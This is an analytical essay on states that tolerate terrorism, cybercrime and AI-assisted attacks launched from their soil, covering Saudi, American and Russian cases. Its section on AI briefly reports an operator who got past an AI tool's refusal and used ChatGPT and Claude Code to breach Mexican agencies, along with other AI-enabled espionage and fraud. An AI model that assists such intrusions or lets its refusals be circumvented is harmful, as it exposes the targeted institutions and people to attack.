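# State Tolerance of AI Misuse Against Foreign Targets

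## What it means for a state to tolerate harm done from its soil

State tolerance of harm abroad means that a government knows people on its territory are harming foreigners and doesn't arrest, extradite or prosecute them. The government doesn't order the harm and often doesn't help with it. Governments have long tolerated terrorism in this way and, more recently, computer crime. The practice now extends to people who use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into networks, extort money, defraud strangers, work under false identities or make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. The host state is the one where these people live or work, and the target state is the one whose people, companies or institutions they harm.

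In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with releasing destructive software around the world, including NotPetya. According to Sherman's *Untangling the Russian web*, NotPetya cost the global economy billions. The GRU is an organ of the Russian state (Chatham House, 2026), so if the charge is true, Russia itself carried out the attacks. Moscow denies the charge. In the 1980s, by contrast, France let Basque separatists who were fighting Spain operate on French soil with impunity. Spain tried to crush the same movement and failed. Both older examples come from the political scientist Daniel Byman, whose account of states that tolerate such groups is still the usual starting point.

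### Knowing, being able, and not acting

Byman (2005), in *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, calls a government a passive sponsor if it knowingly lets a terrorist group raise money, recruit, take shelter or otherwise flourish, but gives the group no direct aid. An active sponsor deliberately helps the group with arms, money, training or sanctuary. A sanctuary, or safe haven, is territory where a group can work without fear of arrest or extradition. "Passive tolerance" is a more general term that covers harm of any kind.

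The definition has three conditions: the government knows what is going on, could stop it, and doesn't. Byman's own list of traits has a different third item, which is that the help often comes from political parties, wealthy merchants or others with no formal tie to the government. This matters for evidence because an investigator who follows the money arrives at a private citizen.

Under the second condition, a government counts as able to act if it has the capacity to stop the help or "has chosen not to develop this capacity". Without that last clause, any government could escape blame by keeping its police weak. Byman still excuses three kinds of government. Some try to stop the help and fail, as Spain did. Some do not know about it, like Indonesia's before 2001, which was unaware of how much support al-Qaeda had there. Others want to act but lack the means. The Wilson Center's *Turning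 a Blind Eye*, a summary of a later talk by Byman, reports that he called for a legal consensus that puts the burden on governments to know what happens on their territory. This is a stricter standard than his definition, under which a government that does not know about the help is not a sponsor.

Telling an unwilling state from an unable one is harder in practice than in theory. Before 2001, Saudi Arabia had no regulatory system that could trace donations to militants. This looks like inability, but Byman adds that its rulers had long known of such gaps and done little to close them. Law can also restrict a government, as when American protections for speech and association covered some of the fundraising for the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The rider suggests that a state does not count as unable if it could change its laws but won't, though few people would want a democracy to give up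 free speech to help another state.

The best evidence that a state can stop such harm is selective policing. *Why the Russian Government Turns a Blind Eye to Cybercriminals* (Maurer, 2018) describes how Russian police in 2012 arrested eight men who had stolen some $4 million from several dozen banks, including some in Russia. Police who could catch these men could presumably also catch thieves who target only Americans. Criminals in the region expect selective policing, since they often write malware that checks whether a victim is local and, if so, does not attack the machine.

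That inference can fail when the victims are abroad, because the server logs and witnesses are abroad too, and local detectives depend on foreign colleagues for both. The inference holds when the target state offers cooperation and gets no reply, and Maurer reports that Russia often does not respond to foreign requests for assistance. The Russian foreign ministry, in turn, calls the arrest of Russians in third countries at American request a legal abuse, and it has accused American investigators of breaking a 1997 agreement to coordinate such cases.

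### From looking away to giving orders

The label "Russian cyberattack" covers front companies, patriotic hackers and ordinary thieves, and Sherman objects that it obscures how much their ties to the government vary. Two scales are meant to classify such ties.

Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) is about proxies, meaning non-state groups that act for a state or to its benefit. His definition includes anyone whose offensive operation a beneficiary knowingly enables, "actively or passively" (quoted in Weber's 2018 review, *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*). The word "passively" extends the definition to criminals whom a state merely leaves alone. Maurer distinguishes three kinds of relationship between states and proxies.

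Delegation means that the state hands a task to a proxy and keeps effective control. The model case is the American military contractor. *Projecting Power* (Mannan, 2020), another review of the book, lists the controls: US Cyber Command requires contractors' staff on delegated work to be citizens with top secret clearance, forbids remote work and can penalise a firm that strays. One example of a delegated attack is the break-in at Yahoo that began in 2014. According to the American indictment, two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, "protected, directed, facilitated and paid" the hackers who did it.

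Orchestration is looser than delegation. The state finds people who already share its aims and gives them money, training or equipment, relying on those shared aims instead of a contract. Mannan's example is a group of Iranian hackers who got into the systems of a dam twenty miles outside New York City. They had started out on their own, and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, later began giving them resources.

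Maurer's third relation is sanctioning, used here to mean passive tolerance, or approval by silence, rather than punishment. In 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet-era statue out of the centre of its capital, despite Russian warnings. Attackers then flooded Estonian networks with traffic, and Estonians lost access to newspapers, bank accounts and government websites. Mannan reports that a pro-Russian youth movement carried out the attacks while the Russian government deliberately overlooked them, and classes the case as sanctioning. Weber, reviewing the same book, classes it as what Maurer calls "Blitz Orchestration", the rapid mobilisation of patriotic hackers in support of Moscow. The disagreement is understandable, because outsiders would see much the same evidence whether a government stayed silent or quietly encouraged the attackers.

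In *Beyond Attribution* (2012), Jason Healey argued that analysts had become fixated on tracing attacking machines, when policymakers mostly need to know which government to blame. He therefore proposed a finer scale, with ten levels of government responsibility from "state-prohibited" to "state-integrated". Nearly all the attacks below came after his paper, and their placement on the scale is a rough reading of the public record.

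| Step | What the government does | Example | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | Canada arrests one of the Yahoo hackers, 2017 | Maurer |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates but cannot stop it | A European country arrests another Yahoo hacker in 2013, before that break-in, and he escapes | Maurer |
| State-ignored | Knows and takes no official action | Online fraud from Russia against Americans and Europeans | Maurer |
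| State-encouraged | Cheers on outsiders who run the attack | The hacker group Killnet hits banks, medical facilities and airports during the Ukraine war | Chatham House |
| State-shaped | Gives the outsiders some support | The Iranian intrusion at the New York dam | Mannan |
| State-coordinated | Suggests targets or other details | The Syrian Electronic Army's work against the Syrian opposition | Weber |
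| State-ordered | Directs proxies to attack | The Yahoo break-in | Maurer |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own cyber staff, who attack | No clear public case | |
| State-executed | Attacks with its own forces | NotPetya | Chatham House |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and proxies together | The $81 million theft from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, which US prosecutors tie to a North Korean front company | Mannan |

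Russia, Iran and North Korea deny the operations that American prosecutors attribute to them.

Passive tolerance is the third step, and the steps on either side of it are the hard cases. Many analysts count an operation as state-backed only above this step. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), for instance, uses Healey's scale and starts at "state-encouraged", so it excludes attacks that a government merely ignores. That is a sensible way to study what governments do, but it leaves a large class of harm uncounted, which shows why tolerance attracts governments.

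People move along the scale as well. The United States had already indicted Alexsey Belan, a Russian hacker, when a European country arrested him in June 2013. He escaped to Russia before he could be extradited, and Russia refused to act on an Interpol notice for his arrest. According to a later indictment, FSB officers then used him to get into Yahoo, told him how to avoid detection by foreign police, and ignored his separate theft of gift card and credit card numbers. Within a few years, Belan had moved from "inadequately prohibited" to "ignored" to "ordered." A target state that treats an ignored criminal as only a policing problem may overlook the risk that his host state could later use him as a proxy.

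### Why governments look away

Byman examined Saudi and Pakistani dealings with al-Qaeda and American dealings with the IRA, and found three usual reasons for passive support: the group has sympathizers at home, it seems to pose little danger to the host government, and the government faces few consequences for doing nothing. People can sympathize with a cause without supporting its violence. Donors ask few questions when the collection is for widows or refugees, and a government that shuts the collection down confronts the cause's supporters as well as its gunmen.

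Profit matters more in cybercrime than in terrorism. Fortune (2021) reported a former CIA analyst's judgement that Russian cybercriminals work with the tacit and sometimes explicit consent of the security services, but noted no sign that the Russian government gained directly from ransomware, which locks a victim's files to extort money. The gains that sources describe go to individuals. Maurer writes that the sums at stake draw in corrupt local officials. He also cites a former FBI agent's account of a Ukrainian accused of card fraud in the United States, whom a judge released after two influential politicians intervened. The man later won a seat in parliament, which gave him immunity from prosecution. When bribes are the motive, the crime is tolerated by some officials at the expense of the others, not by the state as a whole.

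Hackers also give the state a reserve of skilled people it can call on later, sometimes by force. The Soviet Union left behind excellent departments of mathematics and engineering and an economy that could not employ their graduates. By one estimate, only half of Russia's software companies survived the crash of 1998. A person in their twenties with a government cybersecurity job in Ukraine earned roughly $3,000 a year when Maurer wrote. Crime paid far better, and it kept trained people in practice at no cost to the government. Oleg Gordievsky, a former KGB officer who had defected to Britain, said in 1998 that he knew a man caught for cybercrime who was offered a choice between prison and working for the FSB, and chose the FSB. A defector's anecdote is weak evidence by itself, but the Belan indictment describes much the same bargain.

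Some states tolerate harm done from their soil because their police are weak, and a government may have more urgent things to spend money on than the losses of foreign banks. Others tolerate it out of fear. Mannan notes that a crackdown on a popular group can bring a backlash, and that states may keep hackers close so that the hackers leave government agencies alone. Byman examined a claim that Saudi ministers paid al-Qaeda to stay out of the kingdom and found almost no specifics behind it, but he accepted that Saudi Arabia had paid protection money to Palestinian groups.

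### Deniability

Deniability is a state's ability to reject responsibility because nobody can prove its role or because it need not admit one. It depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an act. Chatham House separates three kinds. Technical attribution uses forensic analysis of malware and networks to find the source. Political attribution is one government publicly blaming another. Legal attribution means determining whether the act counts as the state's own under international law. For it to count, the attackers must generally be state organs, hold governmental authority under national law, or act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Tolerance alone meets none of these conditions, though a separate duty to prevent harm may still apply. States disagree about how far that duty extends online.

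A state that tolerates harm done from its soil can deny responsibility more easily than one that orders it, because it has no payments or chain of command to hide. It only has to deny that it knew about the harm or that it could have acted, and it holds the evidence on both points.

Analysts disagree about how much such denials are worth, though they have become less plausible. Maurer wrote in Good Authority in 2018 that for the American government the open questions about an attack were how long attribution would take and whether to publish it. He added that attackers get sloppy when they have little to fear. Journalists have also used public data to expose Russian operations. The intelligence historians Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argued in 2018 that implausible denials need not ruin a covert operation. They noted that deniability was often implausible in the past as well, and that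 an open secret still creates ambiguity, displays a state's reach and lets the other side avoid responding. An essay from E-International Relations similarly argues that the loss of secrecy gave Russia new ways to operate below the threshold of armed conflict with NATO.

Justin Key Canfil came to the opposite view in *Honing Cyber Attribution* (2016). He reasoned that if governments have the best hackers, they must hand attacks to outsiders for some reason other than skill. Maurer disputes the premise for most countries other than the United States. Deniability is the obvious candidate, but in 2022 Canfil argued that proxy conflict in cyberspace may no longer be worthwhile for that purpose. If the target state blames the sponsor anyway, the sponsor has taken on an unreliable agent and gained little deniability.

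*Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* used three surveys to test how Americans react to hypothetical attacks by Chinese, Russian and Iranian actors, and found that using proxies modestly softened their reactions. These surveys are limited evidence of how a cabinet would decide on sanctions. But Canfil's objection applies most strongly to states that run proxies. A state that only looks away has no agent to manage, so it gives up almost nothing for even a small reduction in blame.

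### An illustrative decision rule

These motives fit into a simple rule. It is an illustration, and no government is known to calculate this way. A host state tolerates a group while

B + C > p × S + H

where B is the benefit it draws from the group, C is the cost of policing that it avoids (including any backlash at home), p is the chance that others blame it, S is the penalty if they do, and H is the harm the group does inside the country.

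Suppose, using invented figures, that B is 20, C is 15, S is 50 and H is 10, all in millions of dollars a year, and that p is 0.3. The left side is then 35 and the right side is 0.3 × 50 + 10 = 25, so the state tolerates the harm.

Target states can influence several of these terms. Better attribution raises p, and once p passes 0.5, tolerance is no longer the better choice. Heavier sanctions raise S, but if p stays at its original value, S has to pass about 83 to have the same effect. Because p and S are multiplied, a severe penalty does little when blame is unlikely. At p = 0.1, doubling S from 50 to 100 adds only 5 to the right side. Training, equipment and shared evidence lower C, which has to fall below 5 to change the outcome by itself. Outsiders have less influence over B, though victims who refuse to pay ransoms shrink the part of it that comes from bribes.

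The group mostly controls H, and sensible criminals keep it near zero. Karen Kazaryan, who heads an industry-backed internet research institute in Moscow, told reporters for the Fortune article that the rule is never to work against your own country and its businesses, but "If you steal something from Americans, that's fine." Groups that break this kind of rule lose their protection. Byman found that al-Qaeda's attacks inside Saudi Arabia in 2003 did more to end Saudi tolerance than American pressure had after 2001.

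The rule also shows why it matters whether a state is unwilling or unable. For an unable state, C is very large. If C is 100, the left side is 120, while the right side reaches only 60 even when blame is certain, given the same penalty. Punishment won't change that state's behavior until someone helps it lower C. In a state that could act, pressure can even raise C, because a government that gives in to foreign coercion suffers politically at home. Byman warned that a passive sponsor under such pressure may become an active one.

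The rule's main weakness is that it treats a government as a single actor. B usually goes to one official, such as a police chief, while S falls on another, such as a trade minister.

### What AI alters

Hacking had already given small groups and even individuals worldwide reach, as Maurer observed in *Cyber Mercenaries*, and AI makes that reach easier to attain. In 2025 and 2026, a single capable operator breached nine Mexican government agencies with the help of ChatGPT and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a spring 2026 analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the operator automated reconnaissance across hundreds of servers and went from the tool's refusal to live attacks in 40 minutes. The operator still directed every stage. CSIS also cites the security company CrowdStrike's assessment that groups with moderate resources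 stand to gain most from AI. Many of the criminal gangs that states tolerate fit that description.

When an operation needs fewer people, the host state has a harder time noticing and policing it. One person with a laptop and a subscription has no office to raid, so C goes up and a claim of ignorance becomes easier to believe. The reserve of skills also becomes less valuable, since a government that can rent those skills has less reason to shelter the people who used to supply them. If more targets are hit, more governments will have a grievance, which should raise S if they act together.

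AI can either lower or raise p. CSIS warns that it makes technical attribution harder, because AI-written code and messages lack the habits and language errors by which analysts recognise an author. But the attacker's model usually runs on rented computers, often in another country, and the company that operates it may hold a record of the attacker's requests. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out many-step tasks by itself, had carried out most of an espionage campaign. OpenAI has confirmed that North Korean operatives used its models to prepare for job interviews and complete coding assignments at Western firms. In such cases a company abroad has seen activity that police in the host state may never have seen. The company can close the account or pass the evidence to a target state, which can present it to the host government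 and ask how it intends to respond. The company can't do this if the attacker has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can run on their own machine out of the developer's sight.

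## How states tolerated terrorist groups before and after 2001

Al-Qaeda, the jihadist group that attacked the United States on September 11, 2001, had an income of about $30 million a year. Roth, Greenburg and Wille's *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a staff study for the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry, found that the money came from donors, mostly in the Gulf, and from Islamic charities whose funds al-Qaeda's helpers diverted. Contrary to what many people believed, the group's founder, Osama bin Laden, was not funding it from an inheritance. Some donors knew where their money was going and others didn't. About $20 million a year went to the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan and gave bin Laden refuge, while the September 11 attacks cost only $400,000 to $500,000. The study found no persuasive evidence that any foreign government financed al-Qaeda. But the group needed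 governments to leave its donors alone, and the most important of these was Saudi Arabia's.

### Saudi Arabia and al-Qaeda

The 9/11 Commission's *Al Haramain Case Study* examines Al Haramain, a Saudi charity founded in the early 1990s that worked in at least 50 countries on a budget of $30 million to $80 million. It built mosques, ran more than 20 orphanages and paid for clinics and drinking water. Two government ministers supervised it, at least nominally, and the state gave it money. According to *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (Byman, 2005), most of what such charities spent probably went to relief or missionary work, but militants diverted some of it to buy weapons, recruit and run training camps. A job at a branch office also gave an operative a lawful reason to be in a foreign country. Byman cites a CIA finding that a third of the Muslim charities in the Balkans helped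 terrorist groups.

Recruiting was also easy. In the 1980s the monarchy had praised Saudis who went to fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan and had urged others to pay for the war. For years afterwards, preachers continued to praise jihad abroad, and Saudis became one of the largest nationalities in al-Qaeda.

How much the Saudi government knew is disputed. American intelligence agencies had linked branches of the charity al Haramain to terrorism by 1996. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, the United States gave the Saudi government evidence that al Haramain employees there may have helped to plan the attacks. It also asked about the charity's staff around the world and got no substantive reply. After that, the Saudi government could hardly claim to know nothing. But the 9/11 Commission staff also blamed the US government for sharing little of what it knew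 and for giving higher priority to oil, Iraq and the Middle East peace process.

Saudi leaders denied that they had backed al-Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that the Saudi government or its senior officials had funded the group, but it warned that charities with significant government sponsorship may have diverted money to it (Congressional Research Service, 2004). In July 2003, the Saudi ambassador responded to a congressional report with a classified section by saying that his country had "nothing to hide" but could not answer blank pages, according to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Chas Freeman, a former American ambassador to Riyadh, thought the Saudis were guilty of "negligence and incompetence" but not complicity.

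The Saudi government was certainly incompetent in some ways. Its domestic security service had nobody who could properly trace financial crime, and few officials below the top could make a decision. Other gaps were easier to close. The charity regulations of 1990 applied only to work inside the kingdom and exempted any charity that the king had set up by decree. The Saudis already needed training in financial investigation in 2002, but they were reluctant to host American trainers that year. By the autumn of 2003 they readily accepted them.

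The Saudi royal family gained mainly religious approval from leaving the charities alone. It rules in alliance with clerics who preach Wahhabism, a puritanical form of Islam, and it had relied on them to endorse unpopular decisions such as inviting American troops into the country in 1990. Charity abroad pleased the clerics. A crackdown would have looked like a favor to Washington, and polls that Byman cites found that 97 percent of Saudis had a negative view of the United States in early 2003. The government also believed that it had eliminated al-Qaeda inside the kingdom in the mid-1990s, so it saw little danger in waiting.

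Saudi tolerance ended in stages. In January 2002 the United States proposed that it and Saudi Arabia jointly freeze the assets of eight Saudi organizations and individuals. The Saudis agreed to two, the al Haramain offices in Bosnia and Somalia, but within months American officials were receiving reports that both offices had reopened or had never fully closed. In January 2003 American officials gave the Saudis a paper on al Haramain that identified individuals, branches and methods of moving money. The Saudis responded by promising to close ten branches, a plan the American embassy reported on May 8.

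Four days later al-Qaeda bombed housing compounds in Riyadh and killed 34 people. On May 24 the Saudi government barred charities from paying out cash, using bank cards or sending money abroad from their accounts. It also removed the collection boxes from mosques and shopping malls, a step the American ambassador called a "cataclysmic event". Police arrested between 200 and 500 militants. That autumn the kingdom passed a law against money laundering and terrorist financing and set up a joint task force with the Americans. A second bombing in November killed 17 people, most of them Arabs, and turned more of the public against al-Qaeda.

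The order of events supports Byman's judgement, shared by Roth and colleagues, that the bombings did more than American pressure to make the government want to act. The American evidence still mattered, because it meant the government already had names and branches to pursue when it finally decided to act.

Enforcement abroad lagged behind enforcement at home. The ten branches were apparently still open in August 2003, and there was some doubt whether the head office controlled them. The Washington Institute, an American research organization, quotes a Saudi official as saying that if Indonesia thought al Haramain was active there, Indonesians should deal with it. By mid-2004 the government had announced that it would dissolve the charity, but it had not held any prominent financier to account. A national commission to take over foreign charity work, announced in February 2004, was still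 only planned when the Congressional Research Service (2008) described it. Saudi leaders continued to maintain that no official money went to terrorist organizations. Al-Qaeda's Saudi income fell after 2003, by some accounts drastically, partly because police were stricter and partly because the bombings put donors off.

### The United States and the IRA

The United States was itself a host state in the 1970s and 1980s, when the Provisional IRA was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland. The Irish Northern Aid Committee (NORAID), the best-known American fundraiser for the IRA's cause, emphasized its help for widows and children. Byman estimates that it raised $3 million to $5 million for the IRA. Its support for prisoners' families freed almost £200,000 a year of the IRA's money for weapons in the 1970s. Until Libya began sending arms in the late 1980s, perhaps 80 percent of the IRA's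 weapons came from the United States. One supplier, George Harrison, obtained about 2,500 guns and a million rounds of ammunition. Sympathizers also helped IRA fugitives get new names and jobs.

The US government knew about much of this. It monitored NORAID, which it regarded as a front for the IRA, and watched two senior IRA officers who had come to the United States to revive the network. But for part of the 1970s, the FBI ignored the IRA's efforts. The IRA did not threaten Americans, and politicians who left its network alone pleased Irish-American voters. More than 40 million Americans claimed Irish ancestry, and over 100 members of Congress joined a committee that lobbied on Irish affairs.

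The government's later actions show fairly clearly what it could have done earlier. In the early 1980s police broke up Harrison's network and several others, though courts cleared many of those arrested. A treaty that the Senate approved in 1986 stopped suspects from avoiding extradition to Britain by calling their violence political, a defense that had earlier protected an IRA man who killed a British soldier. The American Civil Liberties Union made the serious objection that the government had no right to harass fundraisers even if the money might eventually pay for terrorism, but that objection applies to donations and does not cover gunrunning.

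The IRA's large-scale arms buying in the United States had collapsed by the mid-1980s. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had made it a major issue with President Reagan, and it embarrassed him because he talked so toughly about terrorism elsewhere. Byman thinks the Irish government's condemnation of the IRA may have mattered more, because Irish Americans trusted Dublin but not London. Losing the weapons hurt the IRA until it found a new supplier in Libya. Losing the money may have mattered less, since the historian J. Bowyer Bell, whom Byman cites, judged that it was "never crucial".

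### Pakistan, Greece and Germany

Pakistan had more to gain from tolerating al-Qaeda than Saudi Arabia or the United States did. Al-Qaeda trained militants to fight India in Kashmir, which both countries claim, and supported the Taliban, whom Pakistan had armed. Byman therefore describes Pakistan as both an active sponsor of the Kashmiri groups and a passive sponsor of al-Qaeda. Pakistani officials knowingly let the two work together. After September 11, the United States pledged $3 billion in aid and made continued tolerance risky, and Pakistan arrested hundreds of suspects, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had masterminded the attacks. President Pervez Musharraf could cite these arrests, and al-Qaeda's repeated attempts to kill him, as proof of good faith. But his 2002 promise to restrain the Kashmiri militants lasted two months, and their networks still sheltered al-Qaeda members.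 In *New state sponsors of terrorism*, Byman (2008) still counted Pakistan, Syria and Yemen among the states that knowingly tolerated jihadists.

In Greece, a small Marxist group called November 17 killed at least 23 people between 1975 and 2002, including American and other Western officials, and for nearly three decades the police caught none of its members. Greek politicians remembered the military dictatorship of 1967 to 1974, so they had deliberately kept the security services weak. Parliament passed tougher laws, but the socialists later repealed them as a danger to liberty. The case fits the rule that a government can't use incapacity it has chosen as an excuse, although many democrats would respect the motive here. Allied pressure, fear for the 2004 Olympics and a campaign by the widow of a murdered British attaché gradually changed opinion, and police arrested most of the group after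 one of its bombings went wrong.

Germany is a doubtful case of tolerance. Byman writes that al-Qaeda recruited and raised money there before September 11 with little interference, and he considers such inaction comparable in importance to the group's haven in Afghanistan. Roth and colleagues traced some of the hijackers' funds to helpers in Germany. Neither account establishes that German officials knew what the group was planning or that they gained anything by leaving it alone. About $300,000 of the plot's money also passed through American bank accounts, at a time when bank controls were designed to detect drug profits and large frauds. Few people would say that the United States tolerated the hijackers, and this evidence does not justify saying so of Germany. The attacks ended this inattention, and nearly every government then adopted laws for freezing terrorists' assets, tied to UN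 Security Council Resolution 1373.

### Research on refuge across borders

Byman chose cases in which tolerance declined, so they can't show how common refuge is or which states usually provide it. Civil war researchers have studied these questions with larger sets of conflicts. In *Transnational Rebels*, Idean Salehyan notes that a government's police and army have to stop at the border, so rebels organize on the other side. He expected foreign bases, refugee communities and certain kinds of neighbor to make civil wars more likely to start and to continue. The target government also has trouble checking what the rebels are doing abroad. His later book, *Rebels without Borders*, combines data from many countries with case studies to examine how sanctuaries turn a rebellion into a dispute between two states.

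Navin Bapat's *The Internationalization of Terrorist Campaigns* (2007) models why a terrorist group moves abroad and why a host state accepts it, and tests the model on 73 conflicts between states and terrorist groups from 1990 to 2001. More capable states were more likely to become bases, presumably because target states hesitate to retaliate against a strong host. His *Understanding State Sponsorship of Militant Groups* (2011) covers deliberate support between 1989 and 2001 and finds that moderately weak states and major powers have the most to gain from it. A sponsor gets bargaining power over its rival but may build up a group it can no longer control. Bapat excluded passive support from this data because the weakest states may host militants they never chose to help.

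Belgin San-Akca's *States in Disguise* studies 455 armed groups over more than sixty years. According to a review in Insight Turkey, the book distinguishes support that a state intends to give from support that a group obtains without the state intending to provide it. States are most likely to give support when they face threats at home and abroad at the same time. Groups looking for support tend to choose strong states and democracies, as the IRA did.

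These findings count against the idea that refuge is mainly a problem of failed states, because the hosts that attract terrorist groups include the states that are hardest to punish. However, all these datasets include support only if someone noticed it, and passive tolerance is easy to miss. Byman points out that intelligence agencies have to measure what a government is not doing, often with information from that same government.

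Bapat's work also complicates the standard advice to give weak hosts training and equipment. Bapat (2011), in *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent*, argues that a host has little reason to eliminate the terrorists if it receives American military aid only while it has a terrorist problem. In the decision rule given earlier, such aid makes policing easier but also gives the host a financial reason to let the group survive. According to de la Calle and Bapat, governments may avoid sanctions for fear of weakening the host so much that the terrorists benefit.

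### Camps, cash and borders

Terrorist groups needed places to train. Between 10,000 and 20,000 foreign volunteers went through camps in Afghanistan after bin Laden moved there in 1996, mostly to fight in the Taliban's civil war. An AI-equipped hacking group doesn't need training camps, because its members can use a model to do much of the work and to learn how to do the rest. One person carried out the Mexican breach. Some large frauds still fill whole buildings with workers, but a small group has no large site that outsiders could photograph from the air.

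Al-Qaeda collected money in the Gulf and spent it on violence elsewhere, whereas an extortionist takes money from victims abroad and wants to spend it at home. Starting an AI-assisted operation may cost very little, so cutting off donations would achieve nothing, but the proceeds still have to reach someone who can spend them on things like rent and cars. Roth and colleagues concluded that cutting off al-Qaeda's money was essentially impossible but that tracing it was a very good way to find the group's people. The same method should work on extortionists if the host state's banks and currency exchanges answer investigators' questions.

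The IRA had to ship rifles across an ocean, and the September 11 hijackers had to enter the United States, so customs and immigration officers had some chance of stopping them. Someone who attacks through a network does not have to cross a border, but borders still keep foreign police out. An AI-equipped group therefore needs protection from arrest and extradition more than the other benefits that safe havens gave earlier terrorist groups.

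The Saudi case is less encouraging when applied to crime. Al-Qaeda wanted to bring down the monarchy and attacked it at home, whereas criminals usually spare their hosts, so target states can't count on them to provoke their hosts into acting against them. But criminals have less popular support than the IRA did. Few voters would protest on behalf of someone who defrauds foreign pensioners, so a government that wants to arrest him may face resistance from bribed officials, but not from a popular movement. Patriotic hackers are an exception, since they can be as popular at home as any militant.

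Riyadh gave American officials little help until they supplied names instead of suspicions. Where an AI company holds records of an attacker's requests, those records could serve the same purpose. Speed also matters more now. When the IRA lost its American suppliers, it needed a government with an arsenal to replace the rifles. An extortionist whose host government turns against him can take his laptop to the next country, so a crackdown in one country will achieve little unless its neighbors are ready to act as well.

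## Ransomware gangs in Russia

Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. Many also steal a copy of the files first and threaten to publish it.

Russia has been the main base for this business. Hackers linked to Russia took 74 percent of the world's ransomware revenue in 2021, according to one count in DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024). The gangs' methods have since become more personal. Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organizations had suffered at least one successful attack. Attackers had threatened employees' relatives or friends at 37 percent of the organizations, and 23 percent reported swatting, a false emergency report made to send police after someone.

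### The bargain

*Hand and Glove* (2025), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, describes the relationship between these gangs and Russia's security agencies as a social contract. Under this contract, the gangs don't attack Russian targets or act against Russia's strategic interests, and they occasionally carry out a task for the state. In return, the state neither prosecutes nor extradites them. Nobody has produced a written agreement, so the evidence is indirect, and it is stronger for some terms than for others.

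Evidence that gangs spare Russian targets comes from their code and from attack statistics. Ryuk, a ransomware program that the Trickbot gang operated, checked a computer's language settings and deleted itself if they indicated a Russian system. REvil, another gang, changed its program to skip Russian-language computers after its first court case, according to DFRLab. In the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which collects publicly reported attacks, SWP found that only 3.6 percent of incidents traced to Russia hit targets inside Russia. The corresponding domestic share was twice as high for China, more than eight times as high for the United States and nearly fourteen times as high for EU members.

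Those percentages cover spies as well as criminals, and spies mostly work abroad. Foreign companies are also richer than Russian ones, but that can't explain why a program would delete itself from a computer it had already reached. The language check shows that the gangs fear the Russian police. It doesn't prove that anyone promised them safety if they attacked only foreign targets, since criminals in any country who want to avoid arrest stay away from victims close to home.

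The best evidence for the favors is a leak of Trickbot's internal chats, which became public shortly after the gang pledged allegiance to the Kremlin in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. The chats showed that the gang had been in contact with the FSB about targeting critics of the government since at least the spring of 2021. Its members did not expect outsiders to read these messages, which makes them more believable than a public boast, although criminals also exaggerate their connections when talking to each other. The Russia-based network behind DanaBot, an information-stealing program, went further and built two versions of it. Criminals could rent one for $3,000 or $4,000 a month. The other was made for espionage and stored stolen data only in Russia, and SWP describes its users as possibly state actors.

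Ruslan Stoyanov, who ran cybercrime investigations at the Moscow security company Kaspersky Lab until the authorities jailed him, has also described this exchange. The Moscow Times' *Arrested Kaspersky Labs Cybercrimes Chief Says Russia Trades Hackers Immunity* quotes him as saying that the state gets the thieves' technology and information and lets them "steal abroad with impunity". He also warned that the hackers would turn back to Russian victims once their patriotism wore off. Stoyanov had reason to be bitter, since he believed he was in jail for threatening the business interests of security generals.

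Russia's refusal to extradite hackers is weak evidence of a bargain with them, because its constitution forbids the extradition of any citizen. Germany's constitution allows it only to EU states and international courts. But Russian law lets prosecutors try citizens at home for crimes committed abroad, and they seldom do so when the victims are foreign. In 2009 American agents went to Moscow to watch the FSB arrest Roman Seleznev, who stole credit card data on a large scale. His contacts in the FSB tipped him off and he got away. He admitted that he had secured protection from the FSB's cybercrime division. The Americans caught him in 2014 on vacation in the Maldives, and a US court sentenced him to 27 years in prison.

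Centre 18, the FSB unit that officially handles cybercrime, also searches the information it collects for hackers to recruit and runs its own espionage operations. A foreign police force that sends Moscow a file on a suspect may therefore be helping the FSB recruit him. German police have caught close to 70 percent of the suspects they have put on their most wanted list since 1999, but they have little hope of arresting the 26 people on it whom they link to the Russian criminal underground.

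Even hackers imprisoned abroad can hope to return to Russia early. Seleznev returned in a prisoner exchange in August 2024. CEPA's *Happy Days for Russia’s Cyber Warriors* recounts that Alexander Vinnik, who ran a cryptocurrency exchange that laundered criminals' money, returned in February 2025 in the swap that freed Marc Fogel, an American teacher. Hackers now count on such trades, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Story Behind a Russian Hacker’s Arrest in the US*.

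### An officer who sold protection

In April 2024 a Russian court sentenced Grigory Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB officer in Perm, to nine years in prison for taking a $1.7 million bribe from hackers. The Record's *Ex-FSB officer sentenced to 9 years in prison for helping Russian hackers* reports that he specialized in fighting cybercrime. He had discovered the hackers in 2016 and approached them for money. They sold stolen American card data and did not run ransomware, but they bought the same kind of protection that ransomware gangs receive.

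The arrangement ended when a different agency, the interior ministry, arrested the six hackers in February 2022 and they informed on him. His lawyers argued that he was guilty of fraud rather than bribery because he had never delivered the protection he sold.

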